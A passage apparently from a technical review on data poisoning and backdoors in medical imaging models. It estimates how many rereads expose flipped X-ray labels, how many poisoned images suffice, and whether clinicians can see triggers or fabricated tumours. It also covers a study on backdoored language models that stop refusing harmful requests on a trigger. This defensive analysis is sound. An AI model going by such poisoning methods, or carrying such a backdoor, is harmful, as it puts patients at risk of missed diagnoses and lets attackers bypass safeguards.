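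The labeling software probably caused most of the errors. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 films, and the original report supported the radiologist on 64 of them. Because the software generates labels from the reports, developers can easily check whether an attacker edited the labels afterward by rerunning the software on the same reports and comparing the results. This won't help if the attacker tampered with the software or the reports.

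Reports also leave out findings. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, had radiologists review 2,160 MIMIC-CXR studies for an enlarged heart. The radiologists confirmed it in 1,080 of them, but the collection's labels had recorded it in only 14 of those (1.3%). In 1,011 of the 1,066 missed cases, the report didn't mention the heart's size, perhaps because the doctor who ordered the X-ray was asking about something else. The labels for fluid around the lungs agreed better with the radiologists, though still not well.

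An incomplete report can cause a diseased film to be marked healthy, which is the same error that Kulkarni and colleagues' attack introduces. These accidental errors therefore hide the attack very well.

Radiologists also disagree with one another. Rafferty and Rajan's two readers disagreed on about 20% of the films, mostly because one accepted the label and the other saw no abnormality or couldn't tell. A faint opacity at the base of a lung can reasonably be labeled either way, so an attacker who flips the labels only on borderline films leaves labels that many radiologists would defend.

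### How many films someone would have to reread

Suppose a carefully labelled collection of 100,000 films has 5% wrong labels by accident. That is optimistic for labels taken from reports, but it matches the upper end of the 3–5% day-to-day error rate for radiologists that Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) cite in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*. An attacker now flips 1% of the labels, which raises the error rate to about 6%. Radiologists reread a random sample to find out whether the rate is higher than it should be. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of films they need is:

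n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.06, this becomes (1.96 × 0.218 + 0.84 × 0.237)² / 0.01², or about 3,900 films. Reviewing them at a minute each would take a radiologist 65 hours. The result could suggest that something is wrong, but it would not identify which of the other 96,100 films are affected.

The calculation applies when the accidental rate is known. If the radiologists have to estimate it by rereading a second, trusted collection, they need about 8,200 films from each collection. If half the labels are wrong to begin with, as in Rafferty and Rajan's samples, detecting a rise of one percentage point requires about 19,600 films.

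Targeting changes the numbers greatly. In each row below, the attacker has flipped 1% of all labels, and the accidental error rate is 5% throughout.

| Where the false labels are | What the radiologists reread | Error rate there | Films needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over the whole collection | Any films | 5% → 6% | 3,900 |
| All on films now marked "no pneumonia" (80% of the collection) | Films with that label | 5% → 6.25% | 2,500 |
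| In one group of patients (20%) | That group's films | 5% → 10% | 185 |
| In one group of patients (6%) | That group's films | 5% → 21.7% | 30 |

(The formula gives 22 for the last row, but it is unreliable for such small samples, and an exact calculation gives 30.)

Narrowing the search to one diagnosis helps little if the false label is a common one such as "no pneumonia", because the false labels are mixed in with thousands of correct ones. It helps much more if the false label is rare. If an attacker adds 100 false "collapsed lung" labels to 300 correct ones, a quarter of those labels are wrong.

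The last row is close to Kulkarni and colleagues' attack on patients aged 0–20. Their training set included about 1,071 films from this age group. If one in five showed pneumonia, flipping 75% of those labels would change about 160, or 0.9% of the training set. So a clinician could detect a targeted attack by reading films from the affected group for an hour, even if a random sample of the whole collection showed little sign of it.

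Choosing which group to read is difficult. A developer who tests all 17 groups at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even without an attack, and a stricter threshold requires more films. An attacker who flips only a few labels won't shift any of these rates noticeably.

### Better ways to reread

The calculation also assumes that the radiologists are always right. If a reader instead gives the wrong diagnosis on 10% of films, independently of whether the label is wrong, the reader would disagree with 14% of the labels before the attack and 14.8% after it, and the sample needed would rise from 3,900 films to about 15,000. If two such readers work independently and only the labels that both reject count as errors, the sample falls to about 6,100 films, or 12,200 readings, which is still fewer than one reader would need. Real readers tend to misread the same borderline films, so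 the gain from a second reader is probably smaller.

*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) offers a good model for double reading. For 650 studies from Cambridge University Hospitals, two consultant radiologists separately labelled each film without seeing the report or the patient's history, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labelled the reports without seeing the films. Hiding the existing label matters because a reader who sees "no pneumonia" may be inclined to agree. But a radiologist who reads a film without the patient's history can also honestly disagree with a doctor who knew it. Having both sets of labels helps distinguish wrong labels from honest disagreements, because a stored label that contradicts both the film and the report is much harder to explain as an honest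 disagreement than one that contradicts only the film.

Random sampling is also a slow way to find individual errors. At a 5% error rate, a radiologist reads 20 films on average to find one wrong label. Software can pick films where the label and a trained model disagree, and send those to the radiologist first. Chaudhry and colleagues do this with a network trained on the possibly faulty labels. They use the network's representations of the images to find where most images for each diagnosis lie. They flag an image if it fits the other diagnosis more than twice as well as the one on its label.

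They tested the method on small public collections with 5% of labels flipped at random. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, it found 80–85% of the wrong labels, compared with 17–42% for a widely used method called confident learning. About four in five of the flagged images were mislabelled, so a radiologist checking them would find errors about 16 times as fast as by checking images at random. On a breast ultrasound collection with only 546 training images, it found 4–7% of the wrong labels, so it may be of little help to a hospital with a few hundred images of its own.

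Random label errors are also easier to detect than targeted ones. If an attacker has flipped most of one group's pneumonia labels, the false labels outnumber the true ones in that group. A network that can recognise the group may then learn to reproduce the false labels and flag the true ones as errors. Chaudhry and colleagues did not test this.

*Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* (2026) applies a similar idea to electron-microscope images labelled by a crowd, using disagreement between the crowd and the model to choose which images a pathologist should check. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) sends selected cases back to the annotators, on the reasoning that people who label repeatedly are more likely to notice their own inconsistencies. That suits honest mistakes, but a dishonest annotator will enter the false label again, so a check against poisoning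 has to go to someone else.

Comparing error rates between contributors also makes sense. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network that almost always identified which of four public collections a film came from, presumably because of differences in scanners, processing and printed text. A model could use the same clues to learn one hospital's false labels as a rule that applies only to that hospital's films. Rereading about 185 films from each hospital or labelling contractor would usually reveal one whose error rate had doubled from 5% to 10%.

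Subgroups need the same comparison. *From Detection to Mitigation* found that radiologists' uncertainty in CheXpert did not fall disproportionately on any demographic group, which is some evidence of what is normal. A cluster of wrong labels in one group would therefore deserve an explanation, though the cause could be innocent, such as a clinic that writes unusually short reports. Testing the finished model by subgroup can reveal the resulting harm later, if the test labels are trustworthy.

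## How many poisoned images are enough

An attacker who needs thousands of poisoned films leaves far more for a reviewer to find than one who needs a few hundred. To measure the dose, researchers can poison a network little by little and watch for the point at which it fails. Lee (2025), in *Gradual poisoning of a chest x-ray convolutional neural network*, took this gradual approach in radiology, using an adversarial attack to corrupt the network and explanation methods to examine it. (A convolutional network, a common design for images, passes small filters across the picture.)

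Adding more poisoned images to one network's training data shows how much corruption that network tolerates, but doesn't by itself show whether a network trained on ten times as many films would need ten times as many poisoned ones. After reviewing 41 security studies, Abtahi and colleagues concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care model whatever the size of its dataset, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. They argue that hospitals therefore can't protect a model simply by collecting more data.

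### Where the figure of 100 to 500 comes from

For convolutional networks used on medical images, the review's summary table lists 100 to 500 poisoned samples, attack success rates of 70% to 95%, and datasets of 10,000 to a million images. Those ranges cover attacks with poisoning rates from 0.01% (100 images in a million) to 5% (500 in 10,000).

Abtahi and colleagues ran no attacks of their own. Their table describes the experiments behind this row as laboratory benchmarks on variants of CIFAR and of ImageNet, another collection of everyday photographs, plus "some medical imaging datasets". The row's main reference is the 2019 journal version of an early backdoor paper. In the 2017 version, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg attacked networks that read handwritten digits and traffic signs, and used no medical images. They reported that the digit attack worked even when backdoored images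 made up only 10% of the training set. The standard set has 60,000 digits, so 10% is about 6,000 images, far more than 500.

The review also cites this paper for the claim that it takes about 200 to 400 poisoned images to compromise a network, whether it was trained on 10,000 images or a million. Gu and colleagues didn't make that comparison in their 2017 experiments, and their traffic sign collection had only 8,612 images. They also let the attacker run the training and change its settings, which a technician who only contributes films can't do.

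The row for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, has a similar problem. Its main reference dates from 2018, about two years before researchers introduced vision transformers. The table's footnote points to ten more references in a supplement, so the figures may have better support than the two main references provide. But those two references don't establish that 100 to 500 images are enough to poison a medical classifier of any size.

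The review's case of 250 poisoned images in a million is hypothetical. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence in a closely related pneumonia scenario as "medium", which they define as support from analogous studies in related domains.

### What the language-model study found

The claim that only the number of poisoned samples matters rests largely on work with text. In the preprint of the review, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2025) credit it to research from October 2025 on poisoned "documents". That research is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, in which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents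 into each training set. In these documents a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

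This is good evidence that a tiny share of poisoned examples can be enough, but weaker evidence that adding clean data never helps, because the models grew along with the data and larger models can learn from fewer examples. In another test, Souly and colleagues kept the model size fixed at 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples was again the main factor in whether the attack worked.

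But most of the clean examples they added were harmless requests, which do little to train the backdoor out of the model. They always used equal numbers of poisoned examples and examples of the model refusing a harmful request.

The number was not completely fixed, since the model needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many of them into the same training steps. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. That might help a hospital that keeps updating its classifier with trustworthy images, although the experiment was on text.

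Poisoned documents and poisoned X-rays also differ in how much a model can learn from each one. Each poisoned document contained 400 to 900 fragments of gibberish, and a language model learns by predicting every fragment. A pneumonia classifier gets only one label per X-ray. For that reason alone, 250 documents aren't equivalent to 250 X-rays, and it would be a coincidence if the same number worked for both.

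### When the number matters and when the share does

Clean data protects a model when it contradicts what the model learns from the poisoned data. No clean film carries the white square, so adding another million clean films barely weakens that backdoor. But if the attacker wants the network to miss pneumonia in women, every correctly labeled film of a woman with pneumonia counteracts the attack, and a larger dataset contains more of them.

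Abtahi and colleagues explain the fixed number by repetition. With three to five passes over the data, 250 poisoned images give the network 750 to 1,250 exposures to the trigger. But the network sees each clean image just as often, so the proportions stay the same. Repetition instead helps the attacker by giving the network time to learn to classify the clean images well.

Suppose 250 films in a million (0.025%) carry the square and a false label, and every other label is correct. When the network gives each film a 95% probability of its true diagnosis, the poisoned films account for 1.4% of the total loss. When that probability reaches 99%, they account for 10%, and at 99.9% they account for 63%. As the network improves on the correctly labelled films, the poisoned films therefore make up a growing share of the error that training can still reduce.

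Real chest X-ray collections have many accidental label errors, so the loss on the other films never gets that low. If 5% of a million labels are wrong, 50,000 mislabeled films contribute to the loss along with the 250 poisoned ones. The accidental errors share no mark, though, so the network may still learn the square on the poisoned films more easily. If developers stop training early, the network has less time to learn it.

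The strength of the trigger matters too. In Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, four older attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs used very different doses:

| Attack | Poisoned images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Convex polytope | 5 | 88% |
| Feature collision | 50 | 92% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 500 | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 | 69% |

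The five-image attack worked on a network whose last layer the researchers retrained on only 500 photographs, and the 500-image attack worked on a network trained from scratch on 50,000. Both attacks poisoned 1% of the training images, so the percentage of poisoned images looks like a better guide here than the number, although the attacks differ too much for a proper comparison.

Schwarzschild and colleagues found all four attacks fragile. When they randomly flipped and cropped the training images, as developers routinely do, the success rate of the five-image attack fell to 19% and the 50-image attack to 51%. Limiting the change in each pixel to 8 grey levels out of 255 weakened every attack, so an attacker who wants the changes to stay faint may need more images. Schwarzschild and colleagues also argue that percentages are a flawed way to measure poisoning, and Abtahi and colleagues cite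 them for this. At a fixed percentage, success still depended strongly on the size of the dataset, but that doesn't mean a fixed number of poisoned images would have worked at every size.

A small number of poisoned films can have more effect if they are labeled with a rare diagnosis. Suppose a million films include 300 with a collapsed lung, and an attacker adds the trigger to 250 others and labels them "collapsed lung". If the training program picks films at random, it rarely picks a poisoned one. But developers often make the program pick rare diagnoses more frequently so that the network learns to recognize them. If half of its picks are labeled "collapsed lung", 250 out of every 550 of those are poisoned, so poisoned films make up 23% of all its picks. The same 250 films would rarely be picked if they were labeled "no finding".

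Small fine-tuning sets have a similar effect, since a handful of images can be a large share of them. If the pretrained network already contains a backdoor, the attack can work even with no poisoned images in the fine-tuning set. Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network for American traffic signs, then retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The backdoor was weakened but survived. The new network classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network that had never been poisoned.

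### Doses in medical imaging experiments

The experiments below used medical images. Some of the numbers are estimated from the size of the dataset, and the two for Kulkarni and colleagues are based on the assumption that one in five patients in the group had pneumonia.

| Experiment | Dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **General loss of accuracy** | | |
| Hanif and colleagues, noise and patch | 5% of training images | No fall in accuracy on clean images |
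| Hanif and colleagues, noise and patch | 30% of training images | Accuracy on clean images fell from 90.8% to 84.7% |
| **Backdoor** | | |
| Nwadike and colleagues, 3 × 3 square on chest X-rays | 40%, or tens of thousands of films | 99.9% success at the best epoch |
| Feng and colleagues, four triggers on skin photographs | 10%, or at most about 2,500 images | Over 99% success |
| *BAPLe++*, bowel tissue | 5%, or about 14 of 288 images | 95.5% and 98.2% success on two models |
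| Jin and colleagues, mismatched images and texts | 0.05% of pairs | 99% success |
| **Harm to one subgroup** | | |
| Kulkarni and colleagues, ages 0–20 | 75% of the group's pneumonia labels: about 160 films, or 0.9% of the set | More missed pneumonia in that group |
| Kulkarni and colleagues, women | 75% of the group's pneumonia labels: about 1,200 films, or 6.6% of the set | More missed pneumonia in that group |
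| *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* | 25% of one group's disease labels | Loss of accuracy where a network could easily identify the group |

The two smallest doses for a backdoor, 14 images and 0.05% of pairs, come from attackers who controlled the training as well as the data. Among attackers who only supplied images, the lowest rate in the table is 10%. Smaller doses might also work, since researchers who want to show that an attack is possible have little reason to look for the smallest dose that succeeds. No medical study in the table repeats Souly and colleagues' experiment, which kept the number of poisoned examples the same while the clean data grew. Until someone does this with X-rays, it is plausible but unproven that a few hundred poisoned films in a very large collection would be enough for a backdoor.

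Lowering a classifier's overall accuracy usually takes many more poisoned images. If an attacker flips 10% of labels at random, 90% of films with pneumonia are still labeled as pneumonia, compared with 10% of healthy films. A network that learned those rates exactly would still rank diseased films above healthy ones, and would lose that ability only if the attacker flipped half the labels. Real networks lose accuracy sooner because they have limited data and memorize some of the errors. *AI-based radiodiagnosis using chest X-rays*, a review, describes an experiment in which Jang and colleagues added different amounts of label noise to three chest X-ray datasets and found the networks sensitive to it.

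The relevant figure for harm to a subgroup is the share of that group's labels that are flipped. In Kulkarni and colleagues' training set, women far outnumbered patients under 20, so flipping 75% of pneumonia labels took over seven times as many films for women as for the younger group. Abtahi and colleagues' scenario, in which 250 to 300 poisoned images in a million cause a classifier to miss pneumonia in one demographic group, is therefore hard to believe as it stands.

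Suppose that group supplies 5% of the films and one in ten of those shows pneumonia, so the collection has 5,000 films of pneumonia in the group. If the attacker labels 250 of them as healthy, 95% of the labels are still correct, and a network that learned these proportions accurately would still give such a film a 95% probability of pneumonia. Flipping 75% of the labels would take 3,750 films. An attacker limited to 250 could flip 75% only in a group with about 333 pneumonia films, which would make up one in every 3,000 films in the collection.

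Abtahi and colleagues assume "carefully crafted" samples, which might achieve more than false labels alone, but the correctly labeled films from the same group would still counteract them. An attacker could avoid this by using an artificial mark that appears on no clean film, but would then have to mark the patients' later films too.

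## Whether experts can see subtle changes in medical images

A radiologist who opens a poisoned image may not notice anything wrong with it. Several of the attacks described so far use triggers that their designers call invisible, often based on their own inspection. Only a few researchers have tested whether other people can see such changes. In their tests, experts noticed added patches and text but missed faint noise. None of these tests asked clinicians to find poisoned images in a real medical training set, so the evidence on that task is indirect.

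### How researchers test visibility

In a blinded test, researchers mix altered images with originals and ask a reader to judge each one without knowing which are which. The test needs originals because a reader who calls every image altered will catch all the altered ones. Researchers therefore need both the share of altered images the reader flags and the share of originals flagged by mistake. A reader who flags 60% of the altered images and 55% of the originals can barely tell them apart, but one who flags 60% of the altered images and only 5% of the originals can clearly see a difference.

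Readers also differ in how suspicious they are, which makes their results hard to compare. A forced-choice test avoids this problem. The reader sees a group of m images, knows that exactly one is altered, and has to pick it. If the reader truly sees the change in a share s of the groups and guesses in the rest, the share of correct answers is:

c = s + (1 − s) / m

With five images in each group, guessing gives 20% correct answers. A reader who gets 36% right has therefore seen the change in only about 20% of the groups and guessed on the rest. Short tests are also unreliable, because over 20 groups a guesser averages four correct answers but gets seven or more about 9% of the time.

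Some researchers instead ask readers to rate an altered image against its original, or to make a diagnosis from each version. The diagnoses don't measure whether readers can see the alteration, since a pathologist may notice an odd haze over a slide and still recognise the tumour.

### Why similarity scores can't replace readers

Human readers are expensive, so many papers report a computed similarity score. A common one is SSIM, the structural similarity index. Software slides a small window over the original and the altered image and compares the two at each position:

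SSIM = [(2m₁m₂ + c₁) / (m₁² + m₂² + c₁)] × [(2s₁₂ + c₂) / (s₁² + s₂² + c₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average brightness of the window in each image, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the brightness, and s₁₂ is the covariance, which measures how the brightness in the two windows varies together. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers near zero. Identical windows score 1, and the final score is the average over all windows.

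That average can stay high even when an image has an obvious mark. Feng and colleagues put a white square of 6 × 6 pixels on skin photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. A typical window of 11 × 11 pixels fits in such an image in 45,796 positions, and at most 256 of them overlap the square. Even if the score fell to 0 in all 256, the average would still be 0.994.

Faint noise can lower an image's SSIM score much more than a white square does. Suppose the brightness in a smooth area of lung has a standard deviation of 8 grey levels, and an attacker randomly makes each pixel 8 levels brighter or darker. With the usual constants, SSIM in that area falls to about 0.74. Hanif and colleagues call noise of up to 8 levels imperceptible. If they are right, a film made up mostly of such smooth areas would score much lower with noise that nobody can see than with a white square that almost anyone could see.

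LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is meant to match human vision more closely. Software feeds both images into a pretrained neural network and measures how far apart their representations are at several layers. It then combines these distances using weights that researchers fitted to people's judgements of distorted photographs. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a bigger difference.

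In *X-Mark*, Kulkarni, Guo and Huang (2026) report LPIPS scores for several marks on chest X-rays from CheXpert. They wanted to protect a dataset from unauthorised use by planting a backdoor that its owner could later look for in other people's models. The table shows some of their scores alongside their own descriptions of the marks.

| Mark | LPIPS | Researchers' description |
|---|---|---|
| Second picture blended into the film | 0.003 | Easily detectable |
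| Fixed patch | 0.009 | Easily detectable |
| X-Mark, a different faint pattern for each film | 0.020 | Visually indistinguishable from the original |
| An earlier method that also varies the pattern | 0.023 | Improbable anatomy, easy to detect by eye |

The researchers consider three of these marks easy to spot, but two of them, the blended picture and the fixed patch, change the image least as measured by LPIPS. The two varying patterns have almost the same score, but the researchers describe one as invisible and say the other produces impossible anatomy. They wrote these descriptions without testing any readers, so the table can't establish which marks a radiologist would see. But either LPIPS or the descriptions must be a poor guide to visibility here.

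Clinical training should also help experts notice the fault with the improbable anatomy. A radiologist knows what a rib or a heart border looks like and might notice one that bends the wrong way. That training probably helps less with detecting a faint pattern that leaves every structure in place.

### What five clinical experts noticed

*StealthMark* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on clinicians. It also aims to protect property, in this case segmentation models, which outline a structure such as a polyp or a chamber of the heart. The method trains a model to change its confidence slightly in response to a particular mark, but not enough to move the outline. The owner can later use the mark to show that a suspected copy is in fact a copy.

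The marks were a small patch, a piece of text, noise and a black edge, all of which attackers also use as triggers. Nobody added them to cause a misdiagnosis, but their purpose doesn't affect whether a person can see them.

Five senior clinical experts independently assessed a random mix of original and marked images without knowing which were which. They noticed the patches and the text, but could not visually distinguish images with black edges or noise from the originals.

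Yu and colleagues don't report how many images the experts saw, how many marked ones they identified or how many originals they wrongly suspected, so readers can't compare the result with chance. "Indistinguishable" could mean anything from guessing to a modest ability to tell the images apart. The paper describes the evaluation as qualitative and lists the small number of experts as a limitation.

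The experts presumably missed the noise because it was faint. A black edge is easy to see, but many ordinary colonoscopy and ultrasound images already have one. Yu and colleagues ran their mark-detection software on unmarked colonoscopy images. It wrongly reported a black-edge mark in 43% to 56% of them, depending on the segmentation model, and the patch in at most 16%. These errors were made by software, not by the experts, but they show how easily an ordinary border can be mistaken for a planted one.

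The experts noticed the patches and text but said that these marks did not affect diagnosis, because they did not cover any clinically relevant region. That standard is sensible for reading a patient's scan. A clinician choosing training images might well apply it too, and would then keep a poisoned image even after seeing the trigger. This is a problem because a patch in an empty corner leaves the anatomy readable but still gives the network a shortcut to learn.

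### A stricter test on everyday images

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a forced-choice test. The attack targets developers who enlarge a small training set with AI-generated images. It adds the trigger while the generator is still making the image, which spreads the change throughout the image and leaves the label correct.

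The researchers told 20 participants what backdoor triggers typically look like, then showed them groups of five images, one poisoned and four clean, and asked them to pick the poisoned one. They used 200 groups from each of three collections: small everyday photographs, larger everyday photographs and pictures of cars.

On average, the participants picked the wrong image 80.22% of the time, compared with the 80% expected from guessing. The error rate ranged from 79.45% to 80.78% across the three collections, so none of them made the task noticeably easier.

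The test was large enough to rule out much ability to see the trigger, on average. Even if only one participant had judged each of the 600 groups, the 95% confidence interval for correct answers would run from about 17% to 23%. After correcting for guessing, 23% correct would mean that people had seen the trigger in about 4% of groups. One participant could still have been unusually good at seeing it, but Xiang and colleagues don't report individual results.

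The finding may not apply in a hospital. Xiang and colleagues don't give the participants' professions, and none of the images were medical. The CIFAR-10 images in the first collection are only 32 × 32 pixels, whereas a chest X-ray can be more than 2,000 pixels wide. Xiang and colleagues argue that other flaws in AI-generated images make a trigger harder to identify. A radiologist looking at real X-rays would see more detail and fewer of those flaws. However, the participants knew that one image in every five was poisoned, and a radiologist would usually have no such warning.

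### Evidence from evasion attacks

Other clinicians have looked at images from evasion attacks, which target a trained model. These tests are relevant to poisoning only in measuring whether clinicians can see the changes. They don't show whether a network would learn a backdoor from the altered images, or whether anyone would find an altered image among thousands of others.

In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) asked whether changes that fool a network would also mislead a pathologist. They trained a classifier to detect tumour cells in small squares of breast tissue. It was right 89% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.96. They then chose 20 squares with tumour that the classifier had identified correctly, and altered each one so that the classifier missed the tumour.

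A pathologist labelled the originals and the altered copies without knowing the correct answers. The researchers made two sets of the 20 pairs to allow for the pathologist's inconsistency. The pathologist found tumour in 17 of the original squares in one set and 18 in the other. In the altered copies, the pathologist found tumour in 18 squares in each set, while the classifier had missed it in all 20.

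The changes did not stop the pathologist from seeing the tumours. The paper also calls the changes imperceptible to trained pathologists, but this test can't establish that, because the researchers asked for a diagnosis and not whether anything looked wrong. Every square in the test contained a tumour, so a pathologist who answered "tumour" every time would have scored 20 out of 20. Only one pathologist was tested, so the result can't be assumed to hold for others.

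The changes may also have been too faint to work as a trigger. Foote and colleagues report that their evasion attacks succeeded every time, even when they limited each pixel to the smallest change that would alter its stored value. In Hanif and colleagues' poisoning experiment, noise of 2 grey levels was too faint to help the attack. An evasion attack exploits weaknesses that a finished model already has, whereas a trigger has to be strong enough for the network to learn it. A clinician who can't see the changes in an evasion attack might therefore still see some triggers.

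A newer experiment, reported in *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026), had a less favourable result for the attackers. It targeted vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer, such as a short radiology report. The attack alters only the background, away from the parts of the image that matter for the diagnosis, and changes each pixel by at most 16 grey levels out of 255.

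Three medical interns, supervised by a senior medical expert, rated the altered images against the originals. They saw 30 cases per scan type for each of three attacks. On the five-point scale for image quality, 1 meant severe artefacts, 3 meant noticeable changes in an image that was still readable, and 5 meant indistinguishable from the original. Images altered by the new attack averaged 3.5, and those altered by the two older attacks averaged 3.1 and 1.5.

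Ghosh and colleagues describe their changes as imperceptible, but the interns' rating of 3.5 is closer to "noticeable" than to "indistinguishable". The interns agreed well with one another (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), so one strict reader probably doesn't explain the rating. But they had the original for reference, and Ghosh and colleagues don't mention hiding which version was which. Someone who knows that an image has been altered may notice flaws they would otherwise miss.

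The same paper gives some support for similarity scores. It used a medical image network to measure how similar the altered images were to the originals, and the new attack scored 0.85, while the older ones scored 0.75 and 0.59. The interns ranked the attacks in the same order. A similarity score may help researchers choose between attacks or spot a crude one, but it doesn't establish a threshold above which people stop noticing changes. The paper treats 0.85 as a sign of strong imperceptibility, yet the interns gave those images only 3.5.

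### How viewing conditions change the answer

None of the four tests with human readers is reported to have let them adjust contrast or magnification. Radiologists adjust both every day, and contrast can make a large difference. A CT scan records density in Hounsfield units, with water at 0 and air at −1,000. The viewer chooses a range of these values, called a window, and the screen shows that range in shades from black to white. Raising part of a scan by 5 units changes its brightness by less than one of 256 grey levels in a lung window 1,500 units wide, but by 16 levels in a brain window 80 units wide.

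A narrow window increases the contrast of the scanner's own noise as much as that of an attacker's change, so it helps most with changes that have a recognisable shape, such as a square or a line of text. Added noise is harder to see because it blends with the scanner's noise. If the natural noise in an area has a standard deviation of 10 units and an attacker adds independent noise of 4 units, the total is √(10² + 4²), or about 10.8. Few people would notice an 8% increase in graininess, particularly since graininess already varies with the scanner and the size of the patient. Added noise may be easier to see in the black area outside the body, if the scanner leaves that area nearly uniform.

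Magnification helps reviewers see small marks, but only if they open the file that contains them. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that chest X-rays often exceed 2,000 × 2,500 pixels, while developers train on much smaller copies, commonly 224 × 224. Shrinking the longer side from 2,500 pixels to 224 makes everything about 11 times smaller. An attacker who alters the full-size X-ray therefore needs a square about 33 pixels across to leave a 3 × 3 square on the small copy, and the larger square is much easier to see.

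Shrinking images also destroys some triggers. In the X-Mark experiments, a subtle warp applied to the films worked only 17% of the time, which X-Mark attributes to the loss of detail. X-Mark's own pattern was designed to survive shrinking and kept working down to 128 × 128 pixels. Heavy JPEG compression probably has a similar effect, because it also discards fine detail. It leaves faint blocks and smears too, so a reviewer has more harmless artifacts to rule out.

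An attacker who can access the small copies can avoid the problem by marking them directly. A radiologist who then reviewed the full-size films in the hospital archive would see clean images. Any visual check therefore has to use the exact files that the training program reads, even though these are often too coarse to diagnose from comfortably.

Seeing the original beside the altered copy probably helps people detect changes more than any other viewing condition. The interns could do this, but the participants in the forced-choice test compared five different pictures without the originals. Someone checking a training set usually has only one version of each image. If the hospital still has a trustworthy original, a person hardly needs to look, because software can subtract one file from the other and reveal a change of a single grey level. The comparison only has to allow for legitimate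 processing, such as resizing.

Better viewing conditions would not help a radiologist recognize a trigger that imitates an ordinary mark, such as a side marker, a stray letter or a black border. With a perfect screen and plenty of time, the radiologist would see every such mark, but most collections contain thousands of them, and the trigger would look like the rest. A pattern across films might reveal it, for example if nearly every film with a certain marker had the same diagnosis, but someone would have to sort the films by marker and compare the labels to notice.

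### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would hide a small number of poisoned films in a large, real collection and ask radiologists to review it with their normal tools. The researchers would warn some of the radiologists and not others, and would count false alarms as well as finds. (Studies of whether experts can recognise wholly fabricated scans come closer to this in some respects, but the fakes they use are a different kind of image.)

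The size of the collection matters because a reader who does well in a balanced test can raise mostly false alarms in a large collection with few poisoned films. If half the films in a test are altered, the reader who flags 60% of altered films and 5% of originals will be right about 92% of the films flagged. In the training set of 8,000 films with 80 poisoned ones, the same reader would flag 48 poisoned films and 396 clean ones. Only about one in nine of the flagged films would be poisoned, and whoever followed them up might give up before recognising a pattern.

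But a reviewer doesn't need to find all 80. Suppose a radiologist could see the trigger in only 4% of poisoned films, the most that the forced-choice result allows, and hardly ever raised a false alarm. If each film had the same, independent chance of being caught, the radiologist would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.96^80) of finding at least one of the 80. Independence is a generous assumption, since a trigger that is invisible on one film is likely to be invisible on the next. Still, a radiologist who seems to be guessing when tested on single images could expose an attack by finding one odd film and asking where it came from.

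## Whether experts can recognise fabricated images and lesions

Besides making faint changes to training images, an attacker can use image-generating software to produce a chest X-ray of a patient who never existed, or to add a tumour to a real scan or remove one. As with clean-label poisoning, checking the labels may not help, because a radiologist who sees the added tumour will probably agree with the label "cancer".

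Fabricated images and lesions are far larger alterations than the faint noise that experts missed in blinded tests, so there is more to notice. In most studies, experts who know that fakes are present do better than guessing, but they miss many fakes and wrongly suspect many real images. The main studies again did not ask anyone to vet a training set, and usually at least half of their images were fake.

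### Tumours painted in or out

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, altered lung CT scans with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes fakes and another learns to detect them. Their software redrew a small cube of each altered scan to add or remove a tumour. Three radiologists then diagnosed 80 scans, unaware that the researchers had altered 60 of them. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with an added tumour, and found no cancer in 81 of 90 readings of scans with the tumours removed. One radiologist mentioned noise near a removed tumour, and nobody reported anything else unusual.

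The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to look for tampering in 20 more scans. According to the paper's results section, the warning reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 70% for added tumours, but only from 96% to 90% for removed ones. The introduction gives the rates after the warning as 60% and 87%. A removed tumour leaves what looks like ordinary lung, so a suspicious radiologist has less to examine. The radiologists also raised many false alarms and had little confidence in their answers. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that a radiologist who expects to be wrong so often may not report a suspicion.

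Cruder tampering was much easier to catch. One of the radiologists examined 20 more scans, ten of which had a real tumour from another patient pasted in by software. The radiologist caught all ten but also called three of the ten genuine scans fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had borders that didn't line up with the surrounding tissue. The review took about two hours, or six minutes a scan, so 1,000 scans would take 100 hours at that rate.

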